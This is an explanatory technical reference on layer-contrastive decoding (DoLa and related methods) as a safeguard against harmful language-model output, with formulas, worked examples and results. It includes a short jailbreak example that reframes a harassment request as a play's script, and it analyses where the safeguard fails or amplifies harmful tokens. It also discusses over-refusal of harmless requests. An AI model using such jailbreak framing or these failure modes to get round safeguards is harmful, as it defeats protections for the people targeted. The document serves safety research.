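# Layer-contrastive decoding as a safeguard against harmful language model outputs

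## What is layer-contrastive decoding, and why might it make a model safer?

Layer-contrastive decoding is a way of choosing the next piece of text a language model produces. Ordinary decoding uses only the prediction from the model's last layer. Layer-contrastive decoding compares that prediction with one from another layer, usually an earlier one, and favours words whose probability rose between the two. Researchers developed it to reduce repetition and factual errors, and some have since applied it to toxic and harmful text. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats layer-wise contrast as a separate family.

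### From a prompt to the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For instance, a model may read "unicorn" as "unic" followed by "orn". At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in several of the experiments below, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it produces that many probabilities at each step.

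Decoding is the rule that picks one token from this distribution. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable sequence. Sampling draws a token at random, usually from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed share of the total probability. All of these rules leave the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged, so a new decoding rule can change what a model writes without retraining.

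### Reading a prediction from the middle of the stack

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 Medium), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (24 in that model). Each layer computes an update and adds it to what came in. If h_j is the vector entering layer j, the vector leaving it is

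h_(j+1) = h_j + F_j(h_j),

where F_j is the layer's own computation. This addition is the residual connection, and the vector at each stage is a hidden state. After the final layer, the output head normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to produce the logits.

Every hidden state has the same length, so the output head accepts any of them. Early exit means applying the head to an intermediate layer's hidden state to get a next-token distribution. Interpretability researchers also call this the logit lens, a name the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist coined in 2020. According to Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, early exit can work without special training because residual connections make the hidden states evolve gradually. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the final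 hidden state as the state entering layer j, h_j, plus the updates from layer j and all later layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero.

Setting the later layers' contribution to zero is arbitrary, and it makes the reading approximate. Their average contribution may be far from zero, and the output head was trained with it included. The way layers encode a given feature also shifts gradually with depth. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes intermediate layers as carrying abstract meaning, which the later layers convert back into tokens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that the readings are poorly calibrated, above all in early layers, because the model was never trained to pass those states directly to the output head.

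The errors can be large. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two openly available models, Belrose and colleagues found that the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged each layer's predictions over many texts and found that most layers' averages differed from the final layer's by around 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a small trained correction to each layer before the head. *DANGERLENS* (2026) lists newer methods, such as Patchscopes and Jacobian transport.

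*PruneCD* (2025) reports another failure, in which the early-exit distribution was almost flat, with a probability of about 0.00001 on each token. Subtracting the logarithm of a flat distribution shifts every token's score by the same amount, so the contrast has no effect on their ranking. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, so even a sharply peaked early-exit distribution shows what information is present at that depth, not what the model will write.

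### From two models to one

The idea of subtracting one prediction from another came from work with two separate models. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) started from the problem that the most probable text tends to be short and repetitive, while sampled text tends to drift off topic. They observed that small models repeat themselves and drift more often than large ones, so they ran a large "expert" model, such as one with 13 billion parameters, alongside a small "amateur" from the same family with 125 million. They scored each token by the logarithm of the expert's probability minus the logarithm of the amateur's.

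In their worked example, the expert assigns much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which would only repeat the preceding text, and just 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The amateur also assigns high probability to the repetitive words, so after subtracting its prediction, "1961" scores well above them.

Subtraction alone can also go badly wrong, because small models are often right too. Both models give the "orn" in "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, so its score is close to zero. The nonsensical token "NetMessage" gets the highest score, because its probability is about three in a billion under the expert and far lower under the amateur. Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility cut-off, which allows only tokens with at least a fraction alpha of the top token's probability under the expert. They set alpha at 0.1. With the cut-off, human evaluators judged contrastive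 decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, averaged across settings. The method needs no training, but it does need a second model. Li and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that matters for safety, which is to choose an amateur that displays the behaviour one wants to remove.

Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, moved the contrast inside a single model and called the method autocontrastive decoding. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, they used layer 24 as the expert and layer 12 as the amateur. They froze the original weights and trained a new output head on every even-numbered layer, rather than using the model's existing head for the intermediate layers. Layer 24 also got a new head so that the comparison would be fair.

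With greedy decoding on Wikipedia text, the method raised a score for variety of wording from 0.21 to 0.75 and coherence slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a word from its broader context, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.51 for a GPT-2 model roughly four times the size. The method brought no such gain in predicting general Wikipedia text, and Gera and colleagues noted anecdotally that it could make the model produce more false statements, or hallucinations.

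*DoLa* (short for "decoding by contrasting layers") later used layer contrast to reduce false statements, which seems at odds with that last remark. Chuang and colleagues dropped the extra heads and applied the model's own output head to earlier layers. In their example, the model is asked for the capital of Washington State. The plausible but wrong answer "Seattle" keeps a similar probability across the layers, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the higher layers, so comparing the layers picks out "Olympia". They reported better truthfulness on several tests with a small added delay. However, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 configurations on errors that models made with confidence and found no meaningful net gain.

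In the notation of DoLa and its successors, q_N is the distribution from the final layer and q_M is the distribution from the contrast layer. A token's contrast score is log(q_N/q_M), which is its log-probability at the final layer minus its log-probability at the contrast layer.

### The safety hypothesis

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a second phase of training, after it has learned to predict text. If this phase mainly changes the later layers, an earlier layer's predictions on a harmful request would still favour the answer the model would have given before safety training. The final layer's predictions would show the same tendency plus a shift towards refusal. Subtracting the earlier layer's predictions from the final layer's would remove what they share and leave the shift.

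In a hypothetical example, a user makes a harmful request, and the first word of the reply will be either "Sure" or "Sorry". The contrast layer gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.10. Safety training has moved the final layer most of the way towards refusal, to 0.45 and 0.40, with the remaining probability spread over tokens that fail the plausibility cut-off. Greedy decoding from the final layer still picks "Sure", and the model complies. Layer-contrastive decoding divides the final layer's probabilities by the contrast layer's, which gives 0.75 for "Sure" and 4 for "Sorry". After rescaling, "Sorry" has a probability of about 84 per cent, so greedy decoding now picks it.

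Part of the appeal of layer-contrastive decoding is that it requires little extra computation or preparation. The model already computes the earlier hidden states on its way to the final layer, so the extra work is mostly a few more applications of the output head. Nobody has to collect harmful examples, train a second model or change the weights. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) emphasized this advantage in *DSCD*, which extended layer contrast from factual errors to toxic text. They argued that earlier decoding safeguards depended heavily on external models or datasets.

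*Who's asking?* (2024) gives the premise some support, as it found that text generated from earlier layers of safety-trained models contained more harmful answers than text from the full models. But the premise also requires the contrast layer to favour the harmful token, relative to the safe alternative, more strongly than the final layer does at the moment of choice. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the layers most crucial for recognising malicious requests are in the middle of the stack, so a contrast layer above them may already contain much of the shift towards refusal. Subtracting that layer would then remove part of the shift the method is supposed to amplify.

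The hypothesis also assumes that the final layer is the safer of the two being contrasted. This adapts an assumption from the work on factuality, where DoLa relies on the final layer as the most mature one. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, criticised DoLa for this because the final layer may not be the most mature.

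### How researchers score a safeguard

A misuse category is a type of harmful request that a policy names, such as harassment, malware, weapons or disinformation. A request for a cruel poem about a classmate falls under harassment. A safety-trained model would normally refuse it, so the user might instead ask for "the villain's lines in a school play" and supply the classmate's name. That second prompt is a jailbreak, which *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes as an attempt to bypass a model's safety alignment.

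A classifier, another language model or a person then labels the reply safe or unsafe. For example, "I won't write that, but I can help you talk to her" should be labelled safe. Dong and colleagues used a trained classifier for their main comparisons, while *Who's asking?* used three human raters for each response. The defence success rate is the number of safe replies divided by the total number of safe and unsafe replies. If 100 requests for cruel poems get 80 safe replies and 20 unsafe ones, the rate is 80 per cent.

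That figure can make a safeguard look better than it is. The human raters could also mark a reply "non-informative", a label they used more often for text from earlier layers, which is less fluent. The formula doesn't account for such replies, so a decoder that produced harmless gibberish could score very well, as could a model that refused everything.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A test that contains only harmful prompts cannot detect it. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore report refusals of benign requests alongside their safety results, and treat a low rate as one requirement for a defence.

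### Who can use it

Layer contrast needs the model's hidden states at every step of generation. A company that runs its own model has access to them, as does anyone who downloads a model with open weights. Dong and colleagues worked with openly available models of about 7 billion parameters. A customer who uses a model through a hosted service normally receives only text, sometimes with some final-layer probabilities, and cannot compute q_M from these. The safeguard also works only when a well-meaning operator controls the decoding, because a person who downloads the weights to misuse them can go back to ordinary decoding.

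## How does the method choose the next token?

For each token, DoLa computes next-token distributions from several earlier layers and picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. It then discards tokens with low probability in the final layer and ranks the rest by how much their probability grew from the chosen layer to the final one.

### Picking the contrast layer

The model first computes its hidden states as usual. DoLa applies the output head to each layer in a candidate set, which gives a distribution q_j for every candidate layer j. It then measures how far each q_j lies from the final layer's distribution, q_N, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average A = (P + Q)/2, this is

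JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/A) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/A),

where each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they have no token in common. The candidate layer with the largest divergence becomes the contrast layer, M.

Chuang and colleagues based this rule on a pattern they saw in LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They asked it who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year, and compared every second layer with the final one as the model wrote its answer. At "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence stayed high into the last few layers, so the prediction was still changing there. At words such as "was" and "the", and at words copied from the question, it was very small from the middle layers on. They inferred that the later layers may be adding factual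 knowledge when the prediction changes late, and that subtracting the prediction of a layer before the change should emphasize this knowledge.

They then checked the pattern on about 3,250 examples from a dataset that labels the names of people, places and organisations. For tokens outside names, the layer whose predictions differed most from the final layer's was layer 0 in 76 per cent of cases. Layer 0 is the token's initial vector, before any transformer layer has changed it. For tokens inside names, it was layer 0 in only 36 per cent of cases and one of layers 20 to 30 in another 59 per cent. The measurement is noisy because the model was reading fixed sentences and may have expected a name where the text had none.

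### A worked example

The example below is the question about the capital of Washington State, with a vocabulary of only four tokens and three candidate layers. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 22 | Layer 28 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| Olympia | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.330 | 0.400 |
| Washington | 0.449 | 0.328 | 0.150 | 0.080 |
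| banana | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Divergence from final layer | 0.154 | 0.074 | 0.008 | – |

Greedy decoding from the final layer would choose "Seattle". DoLa first selects layer 16, which has the largest divergence. It then applies the plausibility cut-off with alpha set to 0.1. The top token has a final-layer probability of 0.5, so a token needs at least 0.05 to remain a candidate, which excludes "banana".

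Each remaining token gets the contrast score log(q_N/q_M). The score is log(0.40/0.05) = 2.08 for "Olympia", 0 for "Seattle" and −1.73 for "Washington". Softmax exponentiates the scores, which undoes the logarithm, so each token's new probability is proportional to the ratio q_N/q_M. The ratios are 8, 1 and 0.18, which give probabilities of 87 per cent for "Olympia", 11 per cent for "Seattle" and 2 per cent for "Washington".

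The choice of contrast layer strongly affects the result. With layer 28, "Olympia" would still rank first, but with only 44 per cent against 36 per cent for "Seattle", because most of the growth in the probability of "Olympia" had already occurred by that layer.

The cut-off serves the same purpose here as in two-model contrastive decoding. "Banana" rose from 0.001 to 0.02, a ratio of 20, so without the cut-off it would have scored higher than "Olympia". The cut-off also protects tokens that both layers predict with near certainty, such as the "orn" in "unicorn".

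With alpha at 0.1, a token passes the cut-off only if its final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. If the top token has more than 10/11 of the probability, or about 91 per cent, no other token can pass, so the contrast cannot change the choice, even if the top token is harmful. Below that level, the contrast can overrule a large lead in the final layer, because it ranks the passing tokens only by how much their probability grew from the earlier layer to the final one. For example, a token at 6 per cent that grew tenfold beats one at 50 per cent that stayed level.

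In pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

```
for each new token:
    compute the hidden states h(0) ... h(N) at the last position
    q_N = softmax(head(h(N)))

    for each layer j in the chosen bucket:
        q_j = softmax(head(h(j)))
        d_j = JSD(q_N, q_j)
    M = the layer j with the largest d_j

    for each token v in the vocabulary:
        if q_N(v) >= 0.1 * max(q_N):
            score(v) = log(q_N(v)) - log(q_M(v))
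        else:
            score(v) = -infinity

    apply the repetition penalty (1.2) to tokens already in the text
    p = softmax(score)
    append the most probable token under p, or draw one at random
```

### Buckets and the repetition penalty

The "bucket" in the pseudocode is a block of neighbouring layers. Chuang and colleagues split the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B and the 40 layers of LLaMA-13B into two buckets each, the 60 layers of the 33B model into three, and the 80 layers of the 65B model into four. To save time, they used only even-numbered layers. They tried each bucket on validation data (examples set aside for choosing settings) and kept the one that scored best.

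The best bucket of layers depended on the task. It was always the highest for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It was always the lowest for FACTOR, where the model must pick the factual continuation of a long passage, and for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The researchers' explanation is that TruthfulQA answers are short and depend on a few key facts, and the model's predictions for these facts are still changing in the upper layers. Longer texts contain many ordinary words that don't need correcting, and contrasting with a low layer disturbs these less.

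A simpler design would use one fixed contrast layer for every token. Finding the best layer takes 16 to 40 trial runs, compared with two to four for the buckets, and that layer may not be the best on new data. For LLaMA-7B, the best fixed layer was layer 10 on one random tenth of the GSM8K training questions and layer 2 on another.

A well-chosen fixed contrast layer often scored higher than DoLa, which picks a layer for each token. On one of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice measures, LLaMA-7B scored 19.2 without contrast, 32.1 with DoLa and 40.0 with the layer fixed at 30. Fixed layers were also slightly better in most of the FACTOR tests, while DoLa scored higher in nearly all the comparisons on step-by-step reasoning. Choosing the most divergent layer therefore makes the method less sensitive to tuning, but that layer is not always the best one to subtract.

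Choosing the contrast layer at random can make a model much less accurate. On FACTOR's news passages, LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell from 61.1 per cent without contrast to 53.8 per cent with a random contrast layer, and the two larger models also did worse than without contrast. Only the 7B model improved, from 58.3 to 60.0 per cent.

With DoLa, the model sometimes repeated its own earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning. Chuang's team therefore added a standard repetition penalty, with a strength of 1.2, that makes tokens already in the text less likely. The penalty improved DoLa's results on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, but worsened those of ordinary decoding. The team did not find that subtracting early layers made the text ungrammatical, even though these layers carry much of a model's knowledge of grammar. GPT-4 rated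 the grammar and cohesion of DoLa's answers as high as or higher than those of answers from ordinary decoding.

### Running DoLa in Transformers

DoLa used to be part of Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used open-source library for running language models. It is now a separate add-on, which according to Hugging Face requires version 4.56.0 or later of the library. The user names the add-on in the `custom_generate` argument of the library's text-generation function and sets `trust_remote_code` to true, which lets the downloaded code run. According to *Generation strategies*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for version 5.4.0, any model can load a decoding method stored in this way.

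The `dola_layers` setting selects the candidate layers and accepts "low", "high" or a list of layer numbers. Hugging Face recommends "high" for short answers and "low" for long reasoning, in line with the 2023 results, and advises against using DoLa on small models such as GPT-2. Chuang and colleagues had found that DoLa lowered GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0 to 22.2 per cent. They suspected that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

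In Hugging Face's code, "low" means every second layer in the first half of the model, and "high" means every second layer in the second half. For models with more than 40 layers, the two options cover the first 20 and the last 20. If a model uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, "low" skips layer 0, because reading it would return the input token. The cut-off stays at 0.1. The code prints a warning if the repetition penalty is below 1.2 but doesn't change it, so anyone who copies only the layer setting runs a different method from the one in the 2023 experiments.

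The code also differs from the textbook description in ways that can change the output. It multiplies each intermediate hidden state by the output matrix without first applying the normalisation used at the final layer. The resulting distribution can be flatter or more sharply peaked than a full early exit would give. When comparing layers, the code computes Σ A log(A/P) where the Jensen-Shannon formula has Σ P log(P/A), and this can rank the candidate layers differently.

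When several prompts run together in a batch, the code averages their divergences and uses a single contrast layer for all of them. The reply to one prompt can therefore depend on which other prompts share its batch. Testing the safeguard with one prompt at a time may not reproduce what users see on a busy server.

### Results from 2023

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA. For TruthfulQA, they used a fine-tuned GPT-3 to classify each written answer as truthful or not and as informative or not. The main score is the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. The table gives each score without and with DoLa.

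| Model | Truthful and informative (%) | "I have no comment" (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Decoding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 10.8 → 10.5 | × 1.06 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 16.7 → 18.0 | × 1.08 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 33.8 → 35.5 | × 1.07 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 51.2 → 54.0 | × 1.01 |

The main score rose by 12 to 17 points. GSM8K accuracy rose by about 2 points, except in the 7B model, where it fell slightly. Scores rose by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA and by 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR. In one TruthfulQA example, the 33B model originally gave 4 July 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. With DoLa, it gave the correct date, 2 August.

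Part of the TruthfulQA gain came from answering more questions. The judge counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative. The 33B model gave that reply to 38 per cent of the questions under ordinary decoding, but almost never with DoLa. The share of informative answers rose from 69.0 to 92.4 per cent, while the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined to comment under ordinary decoding but claimed with DoLa that red shoes make it harder to hide. Answering more often is useful in a test of knowledge, but a safeguard has to make a model decline some requests.

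A small implementation choice can make a large difference to DoLa's results. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, DoLa as described above raised LLaMA-7B's score from 40.6 to 52.2 on a measure of how strongly the model favours true answers. Leaving out the final softmax raised the score to 63.8, which Chuang's team reported as their main result. They left it out only for the multiple-choice test because they found no such benefit on other datasets.

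They also ran two-model contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur for the larger models. It made the 33B model answer "I have no comment" 63 per cent of the time and cut its GSM8K accuracy from 33.8 to 28.4 per cent. They suggested that the small model can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its predictions also removes some of the large model's reasoning. An early layer of the same model lacks that ability, so it is safer to subtract.

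The method added little computation. With one prompt processed at a time, time per token rose from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds in the 7B model and from 321.6 to 324.9 milliseconds in the 65B model. For the 7B model, the extra memory needed during generation rose from 2.5 to 3.6 per cent of the memory the model already occupied.

All of these experiments concerned factuality. Chuang's team said they had not explored reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train models to refuse harmful requests. The LLaMA models they used had only learned to predict text, so their later layers showed no effects of safety training for the contrast to amplify.

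### Learning when to apply the contrast

DoLa applies the contrast to every token, including those that need no correction. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this can cause a mistake early in an answer that later steps build on. In one GSM8K problem, a man has 4 toys for the 4 dogs in a shelter, and more dogs then arrive. With DoLa, the model first calculated that he needed 4 more toys for the original dogs, even though he already had toys for them, and its final answer was 29 toys instead of 33.

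ActLCD adds a small network that determines at each token whether to switch the contrast on. The network receives the intermediate layers' hidden states and logits. When the contrast is off, the model uses ordinary greedy decoding for that token. The network was trained on texts in which every token was labeled with whether the contrast should be on.

The network was trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate the labels, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, to estimate how each choice would affect the total reward for the whole text. The second stage allowed only choices to which the first had given a reasonably high probability. A correct "on" earned 1 point and a correct "off" earned 2. Switching the contrast on unnecessarily lost 1 point, while failing to switch it on when needed lost 5. Zhang and colleagues set these values by experiment.

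Tests of ActLCD covered five models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Compared with greedy decoding, ActLCD raised the TruthfulQA score for truthful and informative answers by 1.3 to 19.8 points and GSM8K accuracy by 0.5 to 7.2 points. DoLa scored below greedy decoding on GSM8K in four of the five models. But GLM-4 9B lost 1.5 points with ActLCD on a test of long factual answers.

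The team tried a simpler rule that turned the contrast on only when the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. With this rule, four of the five models did worse on StrategyQA than with greedy decoding at every threshold tried. Confidence alone seems to be a poor guide to where the contrast will help.

The same experiments are less favourable to DoLa on speed. Using Hugging Face's version, Zhang's team found that DoLa multiplied decoding time by 1.02 to 1.56, depending on the model, and ActLCD added another 3 to 5 per cent. Each early exit multiplies a hidden state by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The extra computation therefore grows with the size of the vocabulary and the number of candidate layers, and recent models tend to have larger vocabularies than LLaMA did.

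Unlike DoLa, ActLCD needs labelled data. A safety version would need examples that mark the tokens where the contrast prevents harm. Those tokens may be hard to identify when a reply becomes harmful only over several sentences.

### Contrasting with a disrupted run

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the subtraction but replaces the early-exit prediction with one from a run in which the model is deliberately disrupted so that it performs worse. Both predictions come from the final layer, so LayerCake is closely related to layer-contrastive decoding rather than an example of it, and it avoids the unreliable predictions that early exits can give.

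The disruption works through attention, which a transformer layer uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Wu's team found that in Llama 2 7B, layers 0 to 4 attended mostly to punctuation and the marker that opens the text, while layers 5 to 16 shifted towards words that carry the meaning of the question. For "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", these words were "most", "popular", "sport" and "Japan". Blocking attention to both groups of tokens in their respective layers changed the model's answer from "Baseball" to "Sumo".

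LayerCake blocks punctuation in one run and meaningful words in another. For each run, it scores a token as

(1 + α) log p_original − log p_blocked,

and then averages the two scores. Here α is a weight and has nothing to do with the plausibility cut-off. If α is zero, the formula has the same form as DoLa's contrast score. A positive α gives extra credit to tokens that were already probable in the normal run, so growth is no longer the only thing that counts.

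On three Llama models, accuracy rose over greedy decoding by 3.8 to 8.1 points on a version of FACTOR and by 1.5 to 3.5 points on StrategyQA. The results here also depended on which layers were disrupted. On a TruthfulQA multiple-choice measure, Llama 2 7B scored 34.2 with greedy decoding. Blocking meaningful words in layers 5 to 16 raised the score to 37.7, while blocking them in layers 17 to 27 lowered it to 29.5.

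LayerCake needs no training, but it has to compute two disrupted predictions alongside the normal one. Wu and colleagues set the layer ranges by inspecting attention patterns, and they leave automatic selection for each model to future work.

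## When can subtracting a layer suppress a harmful token?

Subtracting a layer's prediction ranks a harmful token below a safe one only if that layer favours the harmful token over the safe one more strongly than the final layer does. A short calculation from DoLa's score gives the exact condition and shows when the contrast has no effect or makes harm more likely.

### The odds condition

Suppose that h is a token that would start a harmful reply, s is a token that would start a safe one, and both pass the plausibility cut-off. Each token's score is log(q_N/q_M), so h scores lower than s when

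log(q_N(h)/q_M(h)) < log(q_N(s)/q_M(s)).

Removing the logarithms and rearranging gives

q_N(h)/q_N(s) < q_M(h)/q_M(s).

The left side is the odds of h against s at the final layer, and the right side is the same odds at the contrast layer. The harmful token h therefore scores below s only if its odds are lower at the final layer than at the contrast layer. The derivation is original to this reference and uses the score that Chuang and colleagues published.

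The contrast divides the final layer's odds by the contrast layer's. In the earlier example, this reduced the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" from 6:1 to about 1.1:1, which is why "Sorry" won.

The odds of the harmful token h against the alternative s can fall even while h's own probability rises. If h goes from 0.40 in the subtracted layer to 0.50 in the final layer, and s goes from 0.10 to 0.30, the odds fall from 4:1 to 5:3. After the subtraction, s scores higher than h because its probability has tripled.

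Suppressing one harmful token may not be enough, because a harmful reply can start in several ways. Suppose that between the layers the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.50 to 0.20, "Sorry" rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and "Here", as in "Here is how", rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The condition for "Sorry" to outscore "Sure" holds. But "Here" grows eightfold and "Sorry" only threefold, so the contrast selects "Here" and the model complies. This could happen if training changed how the model phrases its answers as well as when it refuses.

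### When harm falls, stays level or rises with depth

The table shows three invented contrast layers. In every row, the final layer gives h a probability of 0.50, s 0.30 and a third token 0.20, so greedy decoding without contrast would pick h.

| Odds of h against s from contrast layer to final layer | Contrast layer (h, s, other) | After the contrast (h, s, other) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 6 to 1.67 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.67, 0.15 |
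| Stay at 1.67 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Rise from 0.67 to 1.67 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 |

When the harmful token's odds against the safe token fall from the earlier layer to the final one, the contrast works as intended and the safe token outscores the harmful one. When the two layers agree completely, every ratio is 1 and the tokens tie. Sampling then picks one of the three at random, and greedy decoding depends on how the software breaks ties. The contrast has removed the harmful token's lead, but also every other difference between the tokens' final-layer probabilities.

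That loss matters most when both layers favour a refusal. If each layer assigns a probability of 0.80 to s, 0.10 to h and 0.10 to the third token, the contrast raises the chance of sampling the harmful token from one in ten to one in three.

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar weakness in two-model contrastive decoding, called "obvious blindness". In its example, a small and a large model both give a high probability to "Bees", the obvious answer to a question, but only the large model also gives a substantial probability to "Invertebrates". The contrast therefore promotes "Invertebrates", a worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly. Similarly, if a refusal already has a high probability at the contrast layer, subtracting that layer can promote a less suitable token over it.

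When the odds of harm rise with depth, the contrast amplifies the harmful token and can even overturn a safe choice. Suppose the final layer gives h a probability of 0.15 and s 0.60, while the contrast layer gives them 0.05 and 0.50. Ordinary greedy decoding picks s, but DoLa picks h because the probability of h has tripled between the layers, while that of s has grown by only a fifth.

DoLa's rule of selecting the most divergent layer does not prevent this, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the distribution over the whole vocabulary changes, regardless of which tokens gain probability. In the table, the divergence is 0.033 for the layer that suppresses h and 0.066 for the layer that amplifies it, so DoLa would select the amplifying layer if both were candidates.

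A large divergence also doesn't guarantee a change in the odds between h and s. A contrast layer with h at 0.25, s at 0.15 and the third token at 0.60 has a divergence of 0.086, higher than for either of those two layers. But its odds of h against s are still 1.67, so h and s tie after the subtraction. The divergence comes mainly from the third token, which is irrelevant to the choice between harm and safety.

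### The limit set by the plausibility cut-off

A safe token can be chosen only if it passes the cut-off. If h is the top token with probability p, all the other tokens share 1 − p, and with alpha at 0.1 each needs a probability of at least 0.1p to pass. None can pass when p is above the earlier limit of 10/11, or about 0.909, because 1 − p is then less than 0.1p.

Li and colleagues designed the cut-off this way so that a very confident prediction would override the contrast. The cut-off protects confident refusals and confident harmful tokens alike, so the safeguard cannot suppress the harmful replies the model is most confident in.

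The contrast can also lose its effect at much lower probabilities. If h has a probability of 0.60 and eight other tokens share the remaining 0.40 equally, each has 0.05 and falls below the threshold of 0.06. Refusals are prone to this problem because they can begin with "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and other words, which might have a substantial combined probability even though each one falls below the threshold.

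For a given safe token, the rule requires the final layer's odds of the harmful token h against it to be at most 10 to 1. The odds condition then requires the contrast layer's odds to be higher than the final layer's.

A smaller alpha would let more safe tokens through. The general limit is 1/(1 + alpha), so lowering alpha from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the limit from 0.909 to about 0.990. But this would also admit implausible tokens that the cut-off is meant to exclude, such as "banana" in the earlier example.

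### Changing the strength of the contrast

DoLa's score has no setting for how strongly to apply the contrast. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added one to the two-model method. In the notation for layers, their score is

(1 + β) log q_N − β log q_M,

where β sets the strength. Softmax turns this into a probability proportional to q_N × (q_N/q_M)^β, so the final layer's own prediction stays in the formula. At β = 0, the rule is ordinary decoding. As β grows, the choice approaches the token with the highest ratio q_N/q_M, which is the token DoLa picks with greedy decoding. DSCD, the method for toxic text by Dong and colleagues, uses a different formula.

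With this variant, the odds of h against s become

(final-layer odds) × (final-layer odds / contrast-layer odds)^β.

If both layers have the same odds, the second factor is 1 and the final layer's odds don't change. Subtraction therefore preserves content that the two layers share, whether it is a refusal or harmful text. The next table gives the probabilities of h and s that the formula produces for the three contrast layers above.

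| Odds of h against s | DoLa (h, s) | β = 0.5 (h, s) | β = 1 (h, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with depth | 0.19, 0.67 | 0.40, 0.46 | 0.29, 0.62 |
| Stay the same | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30 |
| Rise with depth | 0.64, 0.26 | 0.65, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.18 |

In the first row, the safe token overtakes h once β exceeds about 0.40. In the last row, raising β makes the harmful token more likely, and at β = 1 the result is worse than DoLa's. The formula magnifies any difference between the layers, whether it favors the safe token or the harmful one.

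*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses the same property with two models, subtracting a base model's predictions from those of a version fine-tuned on a narrow set of implanted facts. Raising β amplifies what the fine-tuning added, until the output reproduces the implanted content word for word. A layer contrast would amplify harmful content just as readily if that content distinguished the final layer from the contrast layer.

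Finding one value of β that suits every prompt is also hard. If the odds of compliance with a harmful request are 8 to 1 at the contrast layer and 4 to 1 at the final layer, β must exceed 2 before the model refuses. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one might have probabilities of 0.80 for "Sure" and 0.02 for "Sorry" at the contrast layer, and 0.75 and 0.10 at the final layer. The model starts to refuse this request once β passes about 1.2, so a β large enough to stop the harmful reply would also make the model refuse the harmless request.

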